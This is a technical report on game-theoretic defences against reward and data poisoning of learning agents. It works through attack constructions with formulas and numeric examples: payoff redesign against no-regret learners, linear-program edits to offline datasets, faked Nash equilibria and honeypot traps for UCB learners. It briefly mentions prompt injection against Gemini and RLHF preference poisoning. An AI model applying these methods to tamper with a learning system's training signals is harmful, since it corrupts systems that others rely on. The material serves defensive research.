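# Equilibrium-based defences against poisoning: can learning agents that expect an attack keep equilibrium behaviour?

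## Games, poisoning and three meanings of keeping equilibrium behaviour

Equilibrium-based defences against poisoning protect a learning agent by treating its possible attacker as another player in a game. Poisoning means altering the rewards, data or observations an agent learns from, usually to make the agent behave as the attacker wants. Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, slides for a doctoral examination, proposed an "equilibrium defense" for "attack-aware victims". Much of the literature also calls the agent under attack the victim, but learner is a plainer word. An attack-aware learner assumes an attacker may be present and chooses its behaviour accordingly.

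Most of the work concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Those rewards often come from the public. A recommendation system may learn from clicks and purchases, and a chatbot from the mood of its users' replies, so anyone who can click or reply can tamper with the rewards. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the chatbot Tay, which a group of Twitter users taught to make misogynistic and racist remarks shortly after its release.

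Whether learners that expect an attack can keep equilibrium behaviour under such tampering depends on which equilibrium we mean.

### A game with two learners

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and the payoff each player gets for every combination of strategies. In the game below, two learners, Row and Column, each pick an action without seeing the other's choice. In each cell, the first number is Row's reward and the second is Column's.

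| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Up** | 4, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **Row plays Down** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the strategy that pays a player most, given what the others do. Row's best response to Left is Up (4 against 2), and its best response to Right is Down (1 against 0). Left pays Column more whatever Row does, which makes it a dominant strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only its own. The only one here is Up and Left, because Column always does better with Left and Row's best response to Left is Up. Strategies may also be random, such as playing Up a third of the time, and some games have equilibria only in random strategies.

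Many games have several equilibria with different payoffs, so agents in a game have no optimal policy in the sense that a lone agent does (Wu, 2024, *Attacks and Defense on Normal-Form Games and Markov Games*).

In a zero-sum game the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is another's loss. A general-sum game has no such restriction. The game in the table is general-sum, since both learners prefer Up and Left to Down and Right. The difference matters for defence because in a finite two-player zero-sum game, every Nash equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least that expected payoff against any opponent. General-sum games don't always have these properties.

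A Markov game extends this to many steps. At each step, the current state and the players' joint action determine the players' rewards and the probabilities of the next state. A strategy is a policy, a rule for what to do in each state. Players try to maximise their total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning.

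Learners seldom know the payoff table. They play repeatedly, see their own rewards and adjust. The usual yardstick for how well they do it is regret: how much less a learner earned than the best fixed choice would have earned in hindsight. Over T rounds, if the learner played a₁, …, a_T, the others played b₁, …, b_T, and r is the learner's reward,

Regret = maxₐ Σₜ r(a, bₜ) − Σₜ r(aₜ, bₜ).

Suppose Row plays Up for ten rounds, in which Column plays Left twice and Right eight times. Row earns 8 but would have earned 12 by playing Down in every round, so Row's regret is 4. A learner is called no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. EXP3.P, a standard algorithm for learners that see only the reward of the action they took, achieves regret that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. In two-player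 zero-sum games, no-regret learners find an approximate Nash equilibrium. In general-sum games, they find an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a looser concept. It is a probability distribution over joint actions from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action.

Learners compute their regret from the rewards they receive. If an attacker alters those rewards, a learner can calculate that it has almost no regret while doing badly in the real game. Wu proves that an attacker can use this to make no-regret players settle on a joint action the attacker chooses.

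### What an attacker can alter

A threat model specifies what the attacker can alter, when and by how much, and what the attacker knows. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) emphasise the attacker's knowledge in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They note that an attack that needs little information applies to more systems but is harder to design and usually does less damage.

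Rewards are the most direct target. In the model that Zhang and colleagues study, the agent acts, the environment produces a reward r, the attacker changes it to r + δ, and the agent updates its policy using the changed reward. The size of δ may not exceed a limit Δ at any step. The attacker wants the learner to adopt a particular behaviour, called the target policy. A budget, unlike a limit per step, is the total amount of alteration the attacker makes or is allowed, and a defence that works under one restriction may not work under the other.

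If the learner trains on a stored record of past play, the attacker can edit the record. Zhang and colleagues consider this easier than attacking during play, since the attacker sees all the data at once.

An attacker can also interfere with the loop between agent and environment without changing rewards. It can falsify what the agent observes, replace the agent's chosen action before it takes effect, or change how the environment moves from state to state. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists this last attack alongside reward and action poisoning. Wu distinguishes changing the perceived state from changing the true state. In the first case, the environment continues from the true state while the learners act on false observations, which may differ between learners. In the second, the learners observe the state correctly, but it is one they would not otherwise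 have reached.

An attacker has more options when there are several learners. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents that have finished training, distinguish altering a message in transit from sending a malicious message through an agent that has a legitimate channel. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to generate harmful messages between cooperating agents, then treated the contest between attacker and team as a two-player zero-sum game. The attacker may also be one of the agents, in which case it doesn't need to tamper with anything, because its ordinary actions change the situation the others face. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites earlier poisoning work in which the attacker controls one of the learners, and reports that research on defence had focused on single agents.

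NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reserves the word poisoning for attacks during training and puts attacks on a finished model in a separate class. The attackers' aims also tend to differ. Andam and colleagues describe training-time attackers as pursuing a target policy and later attackers as trying to degrade performance. An attack on a finished policy can do severe harm, but it does not change the policy. The distinction is less clear for agents that never stop learning, because they also learn from whatever deceives them.

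### Three goals

If an attacker adds 3 to every reward that Column receives for playing Right in the table's game, Right appears to give Column 4 in either row, while Left gives 3 or 2, depending on the row. Column does not expect an attacker, so it learns to play Right. The true rewards are still those in the table. Row is attack-aware, meaning that it knows Column may have learned from false rewards, and it wants to do well in true ones. The attacker wants Row's true reward to be as low as possible and faces no penalty for poisoning.

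Row and the attacker are now playing a larger game, in which Row picks Up or Down and the attacker decides whether to poison. Poisoning is dominant for the attacker because it cuts Row's reward from 4 to 0 if Row plays Up, and from 2 to 1 if Row plays Down. Row's best response to poisoning is Down, so the larger game has a single Nash equilibrium, in which the attacker poisons and Row plays Down. Row has fully followed the equilibrium-based defence and earns 1, whereas a naive Row would have played Up and earned 0. But the learners no longer play the original equilibrium. They play Down and Right instead of Up and Left, and earn 1 each instead of 4 and 3.

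"Keeping equilibrium behaviour" can therefore mean at least three things, and the literature often runs them together.

One meaning is that the agents still reach the equilibrium of the original, unpoisoned game. Most people would expect the phrase to mean this, and it is the hardest of the three to guarantee. Making Column attack-aware as well would not be enough. Column sees rewards of 3 and 2 for Left and 4 and 4 for Right, which fit both the poisoned game and an unpoisoned game in which the true reward for Right is 4. The original equilibrium is Up and Left if the rewards were poisoned, and Down and Right if they were not. A rule that chooses actions from observed rewards must treat the two cases alike, so it gets one of them wrong.

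Limiting how much the attacker can change rewards avoids this problem. Left beats Right by at least 1 in the true table, so an attacker that can shift each reward by less than one half cannot reverse Column's preference. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for a single agent using Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight on the next step's reward relative to this one's, and let g be the smallest gap in true long-run value between the best action and the runner-up in any state. If the attacker's limit Δ is below (1 − γ)g/2, the agent eventually learns the optimal policy despite the attack. When γ is 0.99, Δ must be below g/200, so the guarantee covers only attacks that are small relative to the gap.

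A second goal is to play an equilibrium of the larger game that includes the attacker. Wu argued for this because most earlier work fixed either the victim's policy or the attacker's algorithm and had the other side best-respond to it. Wu considered both approaches unrealistic and proposed that the attacker and learners choose simultaneously. Other work seeks a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it.

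The remaining goal is to secure a guaranteed value, which is the least true reward a policy earns under any attack the threat model allows. Up guarantees Row 0 and Down guarantees it 1, the most any of Row's strategies can guarantee. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) pursue this kind of goal in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent sees only poisoned rewards, but they judge its policy by its worst-case performance under the true rewards.

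In the example so far, the equilibrium of the larger game and the best guarantee are the same, because the attacker's gain is exactly Row's loss. They differ once the attacker cares about anything else. Suppose poisoning lowers the attacker's own payoff by 2. Poisoning is still worthwhile against Up, where the damage is 4, but not against Down, where the damage is 1. In the new equilibrium, Row plays Up with probability 1/3, the attacker poisons with probability 2/3, and Row gets 4/3 on average, more than the guaranteed 1. But if the attacker always poisons, Row gets only 2/3 from its equilibrium strategy, less than from always playing Down. The equilibrium protects Row against an attacker with the payoffs Row assumed, but an attacker that loses less by poisoning can push Row below the guaranteed 1.

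### Fixed and adaptive attackers

The value of each of these goals depends on how the attacker behaves once the defence is in place. The simplest attacker fixes its plan in advance. If it poisons a fixed fraction q of the time, and Column follows whatever rewards it currently sees, Row earns 4(1 − q) from Up and 2 − q from Down. Up is better as long as q is below 2/3, and Row can estimate q from experience. Online learning theory, the study of repeated decisions against arbitrary sequences, calls this kind of attacker an oblivious adversary. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) defines an oblivious adversary as one that chooses its whole sequence of losses beforehand.

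If Row has settled on Up because past attackers rarely poisoned, an attacker that knows this will poison every time, and Row will earn nothing. NIST classes attacks that take the defence into account as white-box, meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the system. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns hidden instructions planted in what a language model reads, observes that many academic evaluations use attacks that do not adapt to the defence, and so can overstate the security it provides.

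The attacker may also keep learning during play. Suppose poisoning lowers the attacker's payoff by 2 and each side responds to the other's last move. Row plays Up, so the attacker poisons. Row then moves to Down, so the attacker stops to avoid that loss. Row returns to Up, and the cycle repeats. Ordinary regret is a poor guide here because it compares Row's earnings with what a fixed action would have earned against the same attacker moves, even though the attacker might have moved differently. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret, which accounts for how the adversary would have reacted to the alternative. If the adversary's memory is unbounded, no algorithm whose only feedback is its own rewards can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If the memory is bounded, a general conversion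 gives ordinary no-regret algorithms that guarantee.

An adaptive attacker chooses or changes its attack after learning about the defence, whether it knows the defence in advance or learns about it during play. Zhang and colleagues use "adaptive" more narrowly, for an attack that depends on the learner's current value estimates. Their learner has no defence for the attacker to adapt to. A guaranteed value holds against all of these attackers if they stay within the threat model, because it is a minimum over everything they could do. For the other two goals, success against a fixed attack is weak evidence that a defence will work against an adaptive one.

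This report therefore assesses each of the following defences on four points: its threat model, which of the three goals the learner pursues, how the learner computes its strategy and from what information, and how much of the result still holds when the attacker adapts.

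## How poisoning moves learners that do not expect it

A learner that does not expect an attack treats every reward as genuine, so an attacker can change the rewards to make no-regret learners settle on a joint action of its choice. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) showed that the average change needed per round shrinks the longer the learners play.

### Redesigning a game during play

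In their model, M players repeatedly play a game whose payoffs they don't know. Each player runs a no-regret algorithm and sees only its own reward. The attacker knows the original game and can replace the payoff table before each round. Its target is one action for each player, and this combination need not be an equilibrium of the original game. The attacker incurs a penalty for the difference between the true and altered rewards of the joint action the players choose, so changing cells that nobody plays carries no penalty.

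The attacker builds the new table around the target cell. Let rᵢ be player i's original reward in that cell, d the number of players who play their target action, and ρ a positive number that sets the strength of the attack. Player i's new reward is

- rᵢ + (1 − d/M)ρ if it plays its target action,
- rᵢ − (d/M)ρ if it plays anything else.

When everyone plays the target, d equals M and the added term is zero, so the target cell keeps its original rewards.

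Take rock-paper-scissors, where a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. In its only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time. Suppose the attacker wants both to play Rock, which is action 1 for each, so that the target is (1, 1). With ρ = 0.2, the new table is:

| | Column plays Rock | Column plays Paper | Column plays Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Rock** | 0, 0 | 0.1, −0.1 | 0.1, −0.1 |
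| **Row plays Paper** | −0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays Scissors** | −0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If only one player plays Rock, that player gets 0.1 and the other gets −0.1. Otherwise, both get 0. Rock earns 0 instead of −0.1 against an opponent who plays Rock, and 0.1 instead of 0 against one who plays Paper or Scissors, so it is better by exactly 0.1 whatever the opponent does. With M players, the advantage is (1 − 1/M)ρ.

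Since Rock is always best by 0.1, a player's regret is 0.1 times the number of rounds in which it plays something else. A guarantee of low regret therefore also guarantees that the player will mostly choose Rock, as the attacker wants. Suppose each player uses EXP3.P and has an expected regret of exactly √T over T rounds. Each then plays something other than Rock in 10√T rounds on average, so at least one of them does so in at most 20√T rounds on average. That is up to 20% of 10,000 rounds, but only 2% of a million. The attacker leaves the rewards unchanged when both play Rock. In any other round it changes them by at most 2.2 in total, which happens when it turns rewards of −1 and 1 into 0.1 and −0.1. The expected total change over all rounds is then at most 44√T, and this limit is lower for learners with a better regret guarantee.

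Simulations with EXP3.P followed this pattern. Ma and colleagues chose "everyone volunteers" as the target in a three-player volunteer's dilemma, where some players do better by leaving the work to others. All three players volunteered in 60% of rounds when the game lasted 10,000 rounds and in 98% when it lasted ten million, while the average cost per round fell from 0.98 to 0.05. As the choice of target suggests, a well-meaning designer could use the same method.

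Economists had studied a similar problem, called k-implementation, in which an outsider promises payments to players who already know the game. Wu points out that the outsider can sometimes get these players to choose the target without paying anything, because they work out that they should play it and so never trigger the payments promised for other outcomes. Learners have to discover this by trial and error, so the attacker has to make payments while they explore.

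The formula needs room to set rewards above and below those of the target. If the attacker wants Row to play Rock and Column to play Paper, Row receives −1, the lowest reward in the game, so the attacker cannot make any alternative look worse. Ma and colleagues get round this by raising Row's reward for the target at first, then removing the increase slowly enough that Rock's accumulated advantage outgrows Row's regret. With EXP3.P, the attack's cost can grow like T^(3/4), which is still slower than the number of rounds, T. This attack takes effect more slowly. In one set of runs, the players chose the target in 34% of rounds over 10,000 rounds and in 88% over ten million. Fractional rewards would look odd in rock-paper-scissors, but replacing them with random wins and losses that had the right averages worked almost as well.

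The attacker here alters everyone's rewards, although altering a single player's payoffs can be enough to slow learning.

### Poisoning a record of past play

*Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker that edits the rewards in a fixed dataset before several learners train on it. The attacker assumes only that the learners will play a dominant strategy if the data show one.

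In a one-step game, a learner can estimate the reward of each joint action by averaging the recorded rewards. The average may be off by chance, so a careful learner puts an error margin w around it, which typically shrinks like one over the square root of the number of records. It then treats as plausible every game whose rewards lie within the margins. Optimistic algorithms plan with the top of each range and pessimistic ones with the bottom. The attacker doesn't need to know which kind it faces. It looks for the smallest total change to the recorded rewards such that, for every learner, every alternative action and every combination of the others' actions,

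(average for target action) − w ≥ (average for alternative) + w + ι,

where ι is a small safety margin and the two values of w may differ. The new rewards must also stay within the permitted range. The averages depend linearly on the recorded rewards, so this is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves efficiently. In a game with several steps, the attacker works backwards from the last step and keeps upper and lower bounds on the long-run value of each action.

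Caution about statistical error does not protect the learner, because w measures only how far an average may be off by chance. The learner centres the range on the poisoned average, and the range is no wider than it would be for honest data because the attacker has not changed the number of records. Suppose the true averages are 0.3 for the target action and 0.5 for the alternative, with margins of 0.05. To fool a learner that trusts averages, the attacker has to shift the difference between them by slightly more than 0.2. Fooling a cautious learner takes slightly more than 0.3, so that the ranges no longer overlap. The target is then dominant in every game the learner considers plausible, so the learner plays it whichever of those games it picks. With four times as much data, the margins halve and caution adds only 0.05 to the shift needed per record, although the attacker has more records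 to edit.

If the data are so thin that a joint action never appears, the attacker has no reward to edit for that action. Wu and colleagues prove that the attacker then cannot be sure of steering every kind of learner. If the data cover every joint action, modest precision is enough for an attack to succeed. For example, in a ten-step game with rewards between −1 and 1, an attack is guaranteed to exist if all the reward margins are below about 0.18.

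Poisoning the learners jointly can require much smaller changes to rewards than attacking each one separately. Suppose Row's action 1 gives a reward of 3 or 1, depending on what Column does, and action 2 gives 2 or 0 respectively. Action 1 is already dominant, so an attacker who wants Row to choose it doesn't need to change any rewards. A method built for single agents doesn't account for Column's action, so it would alter rewards unnecessarily because action 2 sometimes gives more than action 1. But a dominant strategy has to be best against every combination of the others' actions. With five learners and ten actions each, every learner faces 10,000 combinations, and on the worst datasets the total change the attacker must make to rewards grows exponentially with the number of learners.

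*Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on two-player zero-sum games that needs smaller changes to the data. It makes the target the unique Nash equilibrium. Each player's target action only has to be strictly better than its other actions when the opponent plays its own target action, because a zero-sum game with such an equilibrium has no other. The paper's example is a dataset of five rounds of rock-paper-scissors, again with Rock as the target for both players, in which Column's rewards are the negatives of Row's.

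| Joint action (Row, Column) | Row's true reward | Row's poisoned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, Rock | 0 | 0 |
| Rock, Paper | −1 | 0.01 |
| Rock, Scissors | 1 | 1 |
| Paper, Rock | 1 | −0.01 |
| Scissors, Rock | −1 | −1 |

Two edits with a total size of 2.02 are enough. With these edits, a player who switches from Rock while the other keeps playing it loses, and the four joint actions missing from the dataset don't matter. The 2023 attack could not have worked here, because it needs data on every joint action. In tests on matching pennies, where both attacks were possible, installing a unique Nash equilibrium took about half as much change to the data as installing a dominant strategy.

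Even slight caution helps when the attacker wants the learner to play a random strategy. Small changes in the rewards change the probabilities in a random equilibrium, so no single mix of actions can be the unique equilibrium of every game within the learner's margins. Neither attack can therefore force a cautious learner to play, say, Rock exactly half the time.

### When poisoning fails or costs too much

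Reward poisoning may be impossible if learners already know their own payoffs. *Inception* (2024) describes how an attacker can fake its own preferences instead. The game itself can also make poisoning harder.

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* considers an attacker that sits between the agents and their environment and can change the agents' rewards, replace their actions, or do both. The paper calls an attack efficient and successful if the total interference and the number of departures from the target behaviour both grow more slowly than the number of steps. Such an attacker has to interfere very little when the agents follow the target behaviour, because they do so at nearly every step.

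This creates a problem for the attacker if the target gives some agent a low reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the target gives an agent 0. If the attacker leaves that reward unchanged and stays within the range, it cannot make any alternative look worse. An attacker that can only replace actions has a similar problem when every other joint action gives the agent more than the target does, because no replacement can leave the agent worse off than the target. The paper uses such constructions to prove that reward-only and action-only attacks fail in some games, even when the attacker knows everything about the game.

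The proof covers only Markov attacks, which depend on the current situation and not on how long the agents have been learning. It therefore excludes the attack by Ma and colleagues, which slowly withdraws extra rewards as the rounds pass. In one-step games, that attack gets agents to adopt target behaviour whose rewards lie at the very edge of the reward range.

The paper also gives conditions under which single-channel attacks work, but concedes that these conditions may often fail to hold. Replacing actions alone works if every state has a joint action that is worse than the target for all the agents. Changing rewards alone works if the target's rewards are high compared with everything an agent could gain later by deviating, which is hard to satisfy in long games. In a ten-step game, the target's reward at the first step must be more than nine times the spread between the highest and lowest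 average rewards anywhere in the game. Since no reward exceeds 1, the spread must be below about 0.11.

An attacker that can change both actions and rewards needs far less than one that can change only one of them. Whenever an agent departs from the target policy, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. Deviating then has no effect on what happens next and always earns less, provided the target policy gives every agent a positive reward. The attacker needs no prior knowledge of the game or the learning algorithms. If it doesn't know which policy serves it best, it can experiment first. When it does so against V-learning, a decentralised algorithm for several agents, its total interference grows like the number of episodes to the power 2/3. A proof that changing rewards alone is not enough therefore offers little assurance when the attacker can also change actions.

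Poisoning a single agent can also require extensive tampering, because of how the agent generalises. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of a list of features describing each state and action. For example, an action's reward in one state might be θ times a single feature, with θ equal to 0.6. If the feature is 0.5 for the target action and 1 for its rival, their rewards are 0.3 and 0.6. If the attacker leaves the target's reward alone, the learner can use it to work out θ, and therefore the rival's true reward. Lying about the rival achieves little, since the learner has many more honest observations of the target. The attacker would have to keep tampering with rewards for as long as the learner kept learning.

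The general test is an optimisation over false reward parameters that leave the target's own rewards unchanged and stay within a fixed size. It maximises the gap ε between the long-run value of the target action and that of the best alternative, across every state the target policy reaches. If the largest possible gap, ε*, is positive, an attacker can steer any no-regret learner at a cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If ε* is negative, as in the example, where it is −0.3, even a standard algorithm with no defences can force the cost to grow in proportion to the number of episodes. If ε* is zero, the argument rules out only attacks of the form the optimisation describes, so it remains open whether gradually withdrawn payments would work.

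Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks, after training a model to find features that made each task approximately linear. Attacks produced the target behaviour in 97% to 100% of the cases the test marked as vulnerable, and failed in 88% to 93% of those it marked as robust. The test predicted well, but the features differed between training runs, and the same task could be vulnerable in one run and robust in another. The result also depends on the target behaviour, so an environment that resists one target may need little poisoning to be pushed towards another. Even when the poisoning required grows with the number of episodes, an attacker able to supply that much can still succeed.

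### Steering an optimistic learner through ordinary play

An attacker that is itself a player may not need to falsify anything. Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, studied a leader that plays repeatedly against a follower using UCB, short for upper confidence bound. In each round t, a UCB learner picks the action with the highest index,

average reward so far + c√(ln t / N),

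where N is the number of times it has tried the action and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for actions it knows little about. UCB works well when each action's average reward stays fixed, but here the rewards depend on the leader, which knows the follower's algorithm and can see its statistics.

The leader first plays a "honeypot" phase, in which it makes one of the follower's actions very rewarding. It then switches to a "trap", in which that action is good for the leader and no longer the follower's best. Kocabay and colleagues simulated this in the following game, with the leader's reward first:

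| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Generous** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Leader plays Selfish** | 1, 0.45 | 0, 0.55 |

The leader played Generous until the follower had received about 1,000 rewards of 1 from A, then switched to Selfish. B was now the better action by 0.10, but the follower, which had tried B only once, kept playing A for roughly 3,500 more rounds. It switched to B when rewards of 0.45 had lowered A's index to about 0.58 and B's slowly growing bonus had reached the same level.

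Kocabay and colleagues prove that a leader can beat its Stackelberg payoff this way. That payoff is the most the leader could earn by committing to one mix of actions against a follower that responds perfectly. To beat it, the leader has to gain more during the trap than it loses during the honeypot, both measured against that payoff. In this game the best mix is to play Generous one time in eleven, which makes A exactly as good as B for the follower and earns the leader 10/11 per round if the follower picks A. The trap would therefore have to last more than ten times as long as the honeypot, but it lasted only about three and a half times as long.

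The simulation still shows a large gain, because its comparison is weaker than the one in the theorem. Over 200,000 rounds, the deceptive leader earned 150,188 if it returned to the Stackelberg mix once the follower escaped, while a leader that used the mix from the start earned 95,009. The perfect-response payoff would have been about 181,818, more than either. The mix makes the follower indifferent between A and B, so a UCB follower with no earlier history divides its time between them. Most of the deceptive leader's gain came after the trap, when the follower's history from the honeypot made it favour A. The leader could also have made the follower favour A without deception by playing Generous one time in ten, which could have earned the leader nearly 0.9 per round. The follower did not lose overall either, averaging about 0.57 per round during the honeypot and trap, against 0.5 under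 the Stackelberg mix.

The other results were mixed. In randomly generated games with ten actions per player, the deceptive leader earned far less than the ordinary one (2,107 against 9,897 over 20,000 rounds). It also did badly in the game above if it stayed Selfish after the follower had escaped. So the work shows that UCB learners can be led into playing a worse action for thousands of rounds, but gives little reason to think that this usually benefits the leader.

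Replacing UCB with EXP3, an algorithm designed for rewards that an adversary may choose, did not help. The deceptive leader's average advantage over the ordinary one rose to 82,765, though it varied widely over five runs. A follower that reset its estimates when it detected a sudden drop in reward escaped the trap after three rounds, and the deceptive leader ended up 527 behind the ordinary one. However, the deceptive leader had not adapted to this detection method, and a drop below the detection threshold would not trigger a reset.

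## When attacker and defender choose at the same time

A defence such as the reset that beat the honeypot trap may fail once the attacker adapts to it. The "equilibrium defense" that Wu proposed in 2022 deals with this by having both sides choose at the same time, instead of holding one side's behaviour fixed. An attack designed against a fixed policy is less dangerous than it looks if the learners would change that policy. Similarly, assuming a fixed attack makes a defence look too safe if the attacker would change the attack.

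Choosing "at the same time" means only that neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. *StratFL* (2026) makes this assumption for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model by sending updates to a server. It argues that in most practical applications, the server and a covert poisoner cannot observe each other's decisions.

### Wu's larger game

Wu's game has one attacker and n learners. The attacker picks a rule ν that assigns a reported state to every true state, and learner i picks a policy πᵢ that assigns an action to every reported state. When the true state is s, learner i sees ν(s) and plays πᵢ(ν(s)), but the reward and the next state depend on s itself. Each learner tries to maximise its own discounted total reward, while the attacker tries to minimise some measure of the learners' welfare, such as the sum of their rewards or the lowest of them.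 Since everyone commits before play starts, the Markov game reduces to one table, with a cell for each combination of ν and policies. This attack deceives learners while they act, and Wu left a training-time version to later work.

With one learner, two states and two actions, the table is small enough to write out. Suppose the two states are equally likely at every step, and the learner earns 1 if its action fits the true state and 0 otherwise. Its average reward per step is:

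| | Attacker reports the truth | Attacker swaps the states | Attacker always reports state 1 | Attacker always reports state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fit the reported state** | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Do the opposite** | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Always action 1** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Always action 2** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without an attacker, the learner would match its action to the state and earn 1. In equilibrium it earns 0.5, because the attacker can always report the same state and leave the learner to guess. An attacker that can report any state makes the learner's observations useless, so none of the original behaviour remains in the equilibrium of the larger game.

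The table soon becomes too large to write down. With S states and A actions, the attacker has S^S rules and each learner has A^S policies. With ten states, four actions and two learners, the attacker has ten billion rules, each learner has about a million policies, and the table has roughly 10²² cells. Wu recognised that size might be a problem and hoped to find special classes of equilibria that are easier to compute. Wu also suggested using a linear program when the game is zero-sum, but that generally works only for two players. If the attacker minimises the sum of two learners' rewards, the game is zero-sum but has three players, and such games are at least as hard to solve as two-player general-sum games.

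In December 2023, Wu listed four projects, all on reward poisoning, and the proposal was no longer among them. Wu's finished dissertation has "Attacks and Defense" in its title, but its four main chapters are about changing rewards to install an equilibrium. Wu ends one of them by encouraging other researchers to study defence.

In *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022), Han, Su and colleagues analysed a game closely related to Wu's. Each agent faces its own adversary, which can report only states near the true one. They proved that the game may have no equilibrium that holds whichever state play starts in.

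A game with two agents shows the difficulty, because no policy is best from both of its starting states. The agents receive a reward in one state and nothing in the other. They stay where they are if they choose different actions, and move to the other state if they choose the same action. If they always choose different actions, their total reward is 100 when they start in the rewarding state and 0 when they start in the other. If they choose at random, it is 50 from either state. To leave the state with no reward, the agents must sometimes choose the same action when they see that state. But an adversary can then get them to leave the rewarding state by showing them the other one.

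Han and colleagues therefore settle for a policy that maximises the worst-case value averaged over starting states, and prove that such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. Wu's table similarly avoids the difficulty by giving each player a single payoff for the whole game. A finite table always has an equilibrium if each learner can draw a whole policy at random before play.

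Han and colleagues approximated their policy by training neural networks for the agents and the adversaries together, with the agents learning to raise the reward and the adversaries learning to lower it. In a task where three agents have to cover several landmarks without colliding, the resulting team scored −401 on average against the trained adversaries. Three standard methods scored between −572 and −516, down from between −391 and −382 without interference. However, the adversaries came from the team's own training, so these scores don't measure how the finished team would do against a new adversary trained specifically to beat it.

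### A poisoner against a data filter

The analysis is simpler when each side mainly chooses a distance. One common defence against poisoned training data finds the centre of the data and discards points too far from it. The defender chooses the cut-off, and the attacker chooses how far out to place its poison. Poison farther out does more damage if it gets through. A stricter cut-off removes more poison but also discards more genuine data.

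Suppose the strict filter costs the defender 3 in lost data and the loose filter costs nothing. Far poison does 8 in damage but gets past only the loose filter. Near poison gets past both and does 2. The defender's losses are:

| | Far poison | Near poison |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict filter** | 3 | 5 |
| **Loose filter** | 8 | 2 |

If the defender uses the strict filter, the attacker does best with near poison. The defender then does better with the loose filter, losing 2 instead of 5. Against the loose filter, the attacker prefers far poison, so the defender switches back to the strict filter. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so the game has no pure equilibrium (one in which neither side randomises).

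The defender can escape this cycle with a mixed strategy, which means choosing between the filters at random with set probabilities. If it uses the strict filter with probability p, it expects to lose 3p + 8(1 − p) against far poison and 5p + 2(1 − p) against near poison. These losses are equal when p is 0.75, and the expected loss is then 4.25 whatever the attacker does. The best fixed choice, the strict filter, guarantees only that the loss won't exceed 5. The attacker's equilibrium strategy is to use far poison with probability 0.375, which makes the defender's expected loss 4.25 with either filter.

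Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied this conflict with a continuous range of distances. An attacker that knows the cut-off places all its poison just inside it. The defender then tightens the filter slightly to remove the poison, and the attacker moves its poison further in. Eventually, tightening the filter again would harm the defender more by removing genuine data than it would help by removing poison, so the defender opens the filter fully and the attacker moves back out. Ou and Samavi argue that a pure equilibrium can exist only if the distance within which poison does no damage happens to equal the distance within which tightening the filter no longer benefits the defender. They consider this very rare.

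They show that a mixed equilibrium does exist, and that the defender's mix must make the damage from poison, multiplied by its chance of getting through, the same at every cut-off the defender uses. In the example, near poison does 2 units of damage and always gets through, while far poison does 8 but gets through only a quarter of the time, so both do 2 on average. If one position did more damage on average, the attacker would put all its poison there, and the defender could loosen the other filter to save genuine data without attracting any poison.

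An exact equilibrium might use any number of cut-offs, so Ou and Samavi's algorithm fixes the number in advance. It finds the probabilities that equalise the expected damage, then adds that damage to the expected loss of genuine data. In the example, the total is 2 + 0.75 × 3 = 4.25. The algorithm then adjusts the cut-offs by gradient descent, repeatedly moving them a small step in the direction that lowers the total.

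Ou and Samavi tested the method on Spambase, a dataset of 4,601 emails, using a standard classifier called a support vector machine. They assumed the attacker controlled 20% of the training data. With two cut-offs, the algorithm chose between removing 5.8% and 15.7% of the data with nearly equal probabilities, and the classifier reached 85.6% accuracy. With three, accuracy was 86.1%, and adding more made little difference. Both mixes did better than every fixed filter they tested. However, the difference between two and three cut-offs is only about seven of the 1,381 test emails, and the experiment covers a single dataset.

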